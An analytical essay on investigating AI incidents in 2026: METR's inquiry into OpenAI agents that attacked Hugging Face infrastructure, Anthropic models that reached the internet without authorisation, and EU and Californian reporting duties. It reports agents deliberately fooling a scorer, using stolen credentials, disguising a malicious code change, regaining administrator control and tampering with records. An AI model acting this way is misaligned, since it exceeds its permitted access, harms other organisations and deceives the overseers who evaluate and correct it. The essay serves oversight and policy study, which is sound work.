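Unlike human operators, many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work, so an investigator can read an agent's reasons for joining an attack as it recorded them before the outcome was known. People interviewed after an accident may remember their reasons differently because they already know how it ended. METR could see from the agents' reasoning that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, often because they thought fooling the scorer would benefit the whole group.

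Written reasoning may be incomplete, and an agent could learn to disguise it. The agents in this incident seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and many were very frank. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write in their reasoning. If a developer did, future investigators might find the reasoning less candid.

Researchers can also run an agent again under different conditions, whereas nobody can repeat an air crash with a different crew. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using the software and instructions supplied with ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. This is evidence that the set-up mattered, but even a reduction that large may not be enough. If one agent in 20 would attack the infrastructure under the original conditions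 and one in 2,000 under the safer ones, about ten agents in a run of 20,000 would still do it. A few could start a larger problem, since a single agent set up the main message board that about 1,200 eventually used.

Investigators need the model that caused the incident to repeat it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution straight after the attack, but it meant that the investigators could not test their explanation of the agents' motive by, for example, telling the model truthfully how the scorer worked. Because OpenAI put the model in restricted storage instead of deleting it, outsiders could still run such tests under tight controls. The Hubble investigators likewise protected the faulty measuring instrument but still repeated an old test on it.

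The agents had also interfered with some of the evidence. The false outputs that METR found were small and obvious tests, and METR saw no sign that agents had managed to rewrite their transcripts afterwards, though a well-hidden change would be hard to find. OpenAI collected its copy of the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator control of the service that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they had changed the messages significantly, but could not rule it out. The remedy is to keep a copy of the record where agents cannot edit it.

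The investigators also had more evidence than three people could read in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of the material. It missed data, made up some differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no evidence that the model was lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Using models from several developers would reduce the chance of a shared bias, though the red-teaming competitions suggest that such models still have some of the same weaknesses.

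In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a "major warning shot". Whether it serves as one depends partly on investigators' ability to examine the next incident, which may involve more agents and better-hidden tampering.

### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. It added a fourth in September after searching roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August.

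Anthropic's explanation differs from OpenAI's. Anthropic says it told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. On this account, the models did not break out of a closed environment. Changing the configuration would be the obvious fix, but an investigator should also ask whether the models noticed evidence that the systems were real and, if so, why they continued. Anthropic's large search was worthwhile because it found an incident that had gone unnoticed for seven months. However, the search does not rule out others, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how often it would miss one.

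METR is also investigating the hacking incidents, but seems not to have published its findings on Anthropic's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* shows that METR's 5 November report on the pace of Anthropic's research was separate from this investigation. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has better terms than the investigators had at OpenAI, so its report on the incidents would show whether better terms lead to a fuller account of what staff knew and did.

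### Duties to report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

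The voluntary code of practice under the Act, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for a first report. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. It must send updates while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should include an analysis of the causes.

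OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so if the five-day limit applied to the Hugging Face attack, a first report was due by 25 July. The limit may not have applied, because the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale but played a smaller part. A law that depends on a model's release can miss incidents in the laboratory, where companies may run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

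California's SB 53 covers large developers' internal use of their models, but it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

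The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so only the clause on deception seems likely to apply. The agents evaded controls and tried to falsify records, but METR found that they were almost always trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, but not to have the agents escape it. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether the clause applies. The incident led both companies to rebuild systems and one to shut down a model, so it should not be this hard to classify. A simpler rule could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers.

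California also keeps the reports confidential. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised annual summary, which may reveal patterns but will not let outsiders examine a particular company's explanation. Confidentiality can encourage candour, as it did among pilots, but they reported voluntarily to a neutral agency in return for protection. Neither the European nor the Californian law creates a permanent body to investigate AI incidents and publish the causes. Both rely mainly on the developer to recognise that it has had an incident, and OpenAI took several weeks to recognise one in 2026.

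### Can a company install a safety culture?

*Unsafe at Any AUC* (2026) argues that a company cannot install a safety culture the way it installs a component. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives this some support. The company had monitoring tools that raised alarms, responders who investigated them, and a safety committee on the board of its foundation. On 27 June the tools raised an alarm and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but decided it was not serious enough to stop.

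NASA's technical authorities likewise did not stop the programme's goals from influencing engineering decisions on Starliner. Adding an office or an alarm does not determine how people will respond when acting on a warning requires a large sacrifice.

However, a rule that requires staff to pause an evaluation unless they can show that an alert is false does not depend on everyone sharing the right attitude. The Navy's SUBSAFE certification is partly based on this principle. Culture is also difficult to measure, and after any accident it is easy to conclude that the organisation's culture was bad. A company can check whether it follows a rule much more easily than whether its culture has improved.

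Culture matters most in cases the rule does not settle. Someone still has to decide which alerts are severe enough to page staff, and whether 30 minutes of investigation has shown that an alert is false. A team that expects trouble for delaying an important evaluation may find reasons to conclude that the alert is false. OpenAI could learn something about this by publishing how many alerts its staff receive, how often they pause an evaluation, and how many of those pauses managers later criticise.
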